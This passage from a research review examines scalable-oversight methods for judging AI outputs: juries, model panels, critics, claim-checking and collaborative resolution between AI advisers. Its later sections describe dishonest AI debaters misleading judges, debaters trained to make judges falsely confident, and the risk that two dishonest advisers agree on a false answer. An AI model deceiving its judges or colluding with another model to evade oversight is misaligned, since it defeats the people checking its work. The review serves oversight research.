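Carro and colleagues tested juries by sorting individual judges into 72 groups of three after the fact. The members of each group had separately read the same debate about a little-known technology. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases from before to after the debate were statistically significant.

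Most of this improvement came from the debate. Individual group members became 13 percentage points more accurate, compared with 19 points for the groups. Comparing groups with individuals after the debate is a better way to measure what voting added. Across the three experiments that supplied the group members, 58.6% of all judges were right after reading a debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would have a correct majority 62.8% of the time, very close to the 62.5% that Carro and colleagues found.

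This result doesn't show that people's errors were independent. With only 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so voting may have added nothing. The advantage of weighting votes by confidence is even less certain, since it amounts to two more correct groups out of 72.

Prior beliefs made a much bigger difference. In groups where most members began with a true general belief about the technology, the majority was right 83% of the time after the debate, compared with 70% for individuals with a true belief. In groups where most members began with a false belief, the majority was right 42% of the time, compared with 44% for individuals with a false belief. There were only 36 groups of each kind, but the pattern is consistent with the arithmetic for jurors who share a misconception.

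Discussion among judges after the debate did not measurably improve their accuracy. In another of the experiments, 127 people read a debate, gave a verdict, and then joined a chat room with one to three other judges and a neutral coordinator for 3 to 10 minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Seven people switched from the true statement to the false one, and six switched the other way.

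Someone who solves the Wason card task can prove the answer to a group. These judges couldn't look anything up, so a judge who suspected that Concorde was real had no way to prove it.

Another 105 people had their discussion with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

Pooled votes did much better in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where they were right up to 98% of the time in debates without questions from the judge. But individual judges were right 88% of the time, and five independent judges with that accuracy would have a correct majority almost 99% of the time. The setting was also easier, because debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, and judges were unlikely to share a misconception about a story they hadn't read. The 98% figure is also the best of several results,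 and picking the best usually overstates accuracy a little.

A panel's value depends on how developers use its verdict. If the verdict decides whether to accept a single output, a random mistake matters, and extra judges can prevent it. In training, systematic errors do more harm than random ones, so a panel helps mainly if most of its members don't share the same errors.

### Panels of models

Model judges are cheaper than people, so developers may want to build panels from them. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how noisy a panel's combined vote is. It implies that K judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth this many independent judges:

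K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Nine judges provide as much information as nine independent judges if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0, about two if it is 0.44, and one if it is 1. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-model panels was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

Using models from different developers doesn't make their verdicts independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine leading models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together, they supplied about as much information as two independent judges.

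Carro and colleagues also tried panels of AI models instructed to hold true or false general beliefs. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss the debate until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In discussions without that requirement, a copy that was alone in holding the correct answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a copy that was alone in holding the wrong answer.

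Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from five models, raising their score from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had given these judges different personas, so the benefit could have come from the mix of models, the mix of personas, or both. They didn't test whether a mixed panel does better than a uniform one when the judges simply vote.

### Checking claims

A critic can give judges something new to check, while voting can only combine what they already think. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, a critic helped some model judges. A strong model wrote a computer program or solved a visual puzzle, and another copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with a form of consultancy, in which the first copy defended its own answer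 without a critic. Neither copy had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

The table shows how much better judges did with debate than with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. The last two columns, from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

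| Debater → judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

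Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge kept checking claims. In the other two, the critic had little or no advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to show which of these conditions matters more, or whether both reflect more capable models. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

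One programming task was to build a tree (a branching diagram) of n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A point's subtree size counts that point and everything below it. The program rejected only totals smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge checked the program against the examples supplied with the problem, found that it passed, and approved it.

The critic pointed out that the total can never be less than 2n − 1. The judge then tried three points with a requested total of 3. The smallest possible total is 5, because the top point counts for three and each of the two points below it counts for one. The program should have rejected the request but didn't, so the judge changed its verdict. The judge could do this without solving the whole problem because the critic had narrowed the question to a small sum.

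A correct criticism can still fail if the judge doesn't check it. In another debate, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for an input of 0. The judge wrote out a table of tests, but in the row for 0 it described a special rule that the program didn't contain. It then confidently rejected the criticism.

One critique produced most of the benefit. In the three pairings where debate helped, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Arnesen, Rein and Michael similarly found that one-turn debates were as accurate as two-turn debates. Elasky and colleagues warn that rebuttals may still be useful in training, but they didn't test this.

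All of these judges were models, but there is some evidence that critiques help people too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites work by Saunders and colleagues and by McAleese and colleagues, in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critiques also sometimes described flaws that didn't exist.

### When checking misleads

Checking a few claims can also make a judge less accurate. In an informal experiment reported in August 2026, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, debated 106 questions about three invented continents. The debaters had a page-length description of each continent, which the judge couldn't read. The judge could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported a statement, and it answered yes, no or not addressed. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

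| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

The smaller judge mostly went wrong by checking a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater, then taking a "yes" as evidence that this debater had the better case. The larger judge more often went wrong when it checked a broadly true statement from the honest debater and received a "no". In one case, it checked whether a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but no dispute, so the checking model should have returned "not addressed", but it returned "no". A more reliable checker would help with errors of this kind, but not with irrelevant checks.

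The larger judge's error rate fell to zero with twenty checks, but this result comes from only 39 debates. The larger judge was also the same model as the debaters, so its only disadvantage was its lack of information.

Confirming a debater's statement is often weak evidence of honesty, because a skilled liar mostly says true things. Suppose 95% of an honest debater's statements are true and 90% of a dishonest one's are. An undecided judge who confirms one statement should be only 51% confident that the debater who made it is the honest one. If the statement is false, her confidence should fall to 33%. She learns more by checking statements that are likely to be false, and an opponent who knows the subject can point her to them. The statements must also matter to the answer.

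This experiment had no human judges. People may be better at noticing irrelevant statements, but they can also misread the result of a check, as participants did when they researched GPT-4's answers in a study by Recchia and colleagues.

### Changing how each judge decides

Developers could accept only confident verdicts and send the other cases to an expert. Researchers have tested this on people by sorting their verdicts by confidence after the experiment. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, accepting only verdicts given with at least 85% confidence would have sent nearly three quarters of the cases to an expert. The judges had already got about 56% of those cases right, and a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still have been wrong.

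A judge's confidence may be a worse guide to whether the verdict is correct once developers reward debaters for winning. If only confident verdicts count, a debater gains by making the judge feel sure, as the lone consultants did in that experiment, whether or not the debater is right. A confidence threshold that works on ordinary debates therefore needs retesting on debates between trained debaters.

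Swapping the speaking order takes far fewer resources. Carro and colleagues produced every debate in both orders, including those that people read. This keeps speaking order from favouring one side across the experiment, but it doesn't test whether a swap makes any given verdict more accurate.

A panel could split its judges between the two speaking orders of the same debate. Suppose judges choose the true side 75% of the time when it speaks first and 45% of the time when it speaks second. If all three judges see the same order, chosen at random, the majority is right 63.5% of the time. If two see one order and the third sees the other, the majority is right 65.3% of the time, a small gain that requires no extra judges.

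A rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to score, might stop judges from relying on an overall impression. Wachsmuth and colleagues had people rate arguments on 15 dimensions, but these ratings can't show whether a rubric helps people choose the true side, because there was no answer key.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested model judges that used rubrics. Combining several models' scores did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of tasks. In 82 of the 83 cases where one judge, Jev, was confidently wrong, the median score of three other models was the same wrong answer. Some of the reference answers may have been wrong, which would make the judges appear to share errors. Still, the result gives little reason to think that models that share a rubric make different mistakes.

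A rubric for debates would also need the right criteria. In the detective-story experiment, Liu and colleagues found that no kind of reason judges gave for their verdicts made them less susceptible to the altered styles. But the judges chose their own reasons and explained them only after deciding. Requiring judges to assess the evidence before giving a verdict could work better.

Training people to judge probably requires feedback. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues needed feedback to learn that an adviser was unreliable, and knowing about a bias did not protect judges from it in the detective-story experiment. Judges could practise on debates with known answers and find out whether each verdict was right. The practice debates would have to include the tricks that trained debaters use, because a judge who has practised only on clumsy lies may become more confident without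 getting better at spotting skilful ones.

### Resolving disagreements together

In a debate, neither side can admit that it was wrong without losing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a method that lets AI advisers change their answers. Two advisers answer a question separately. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, meaning the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker model then gives the final answer.

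The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one adviser was right at first. The table shows how often the final answer was correct, averaged over the tests for each pair of advisers. The last row is not one of their proposed methods, but it can be calculated from their figures.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
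| Judge without advisers | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent cases | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always following the stronger adviser | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Collaborative resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and test, but most of the improvement came from one pair of advisers. With the other pair, judges did better when they read two independent cases. A judge who always followed the stronger adviser would have done slightly better overall, but would have to know which adviser was stronger.

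The judge contributed very little to these results. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases. In the tests where Jiang and colleagues report the judge's response to an agreed answer, the judge accepted it 605 times out of 607. The method's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on whether the advisers settle on the right answer. They settled on the wrong one in more than a third of cases, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

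Collaborative resolution helped most when the judge was weakest. With the two stronger judges, debate was about three percentage points more accurate. All of the judges were models, so it is unclear which method would work better with human judges. A person might question an agreed answer more than these judges did, or might trust it more because two AI systems had reached it.

The method also assumes that the advisers are trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues say that debate and collaborative resolution are similarly vulnerable to dishonest models, but the risk seems greater in collaborative resolution because the advisers aren't opponents. In a debate, each side gains by exposing the other's lies. Two dishonest advisers who are free to agree could settle on the same false answer, leaving the judge with no argument against it.
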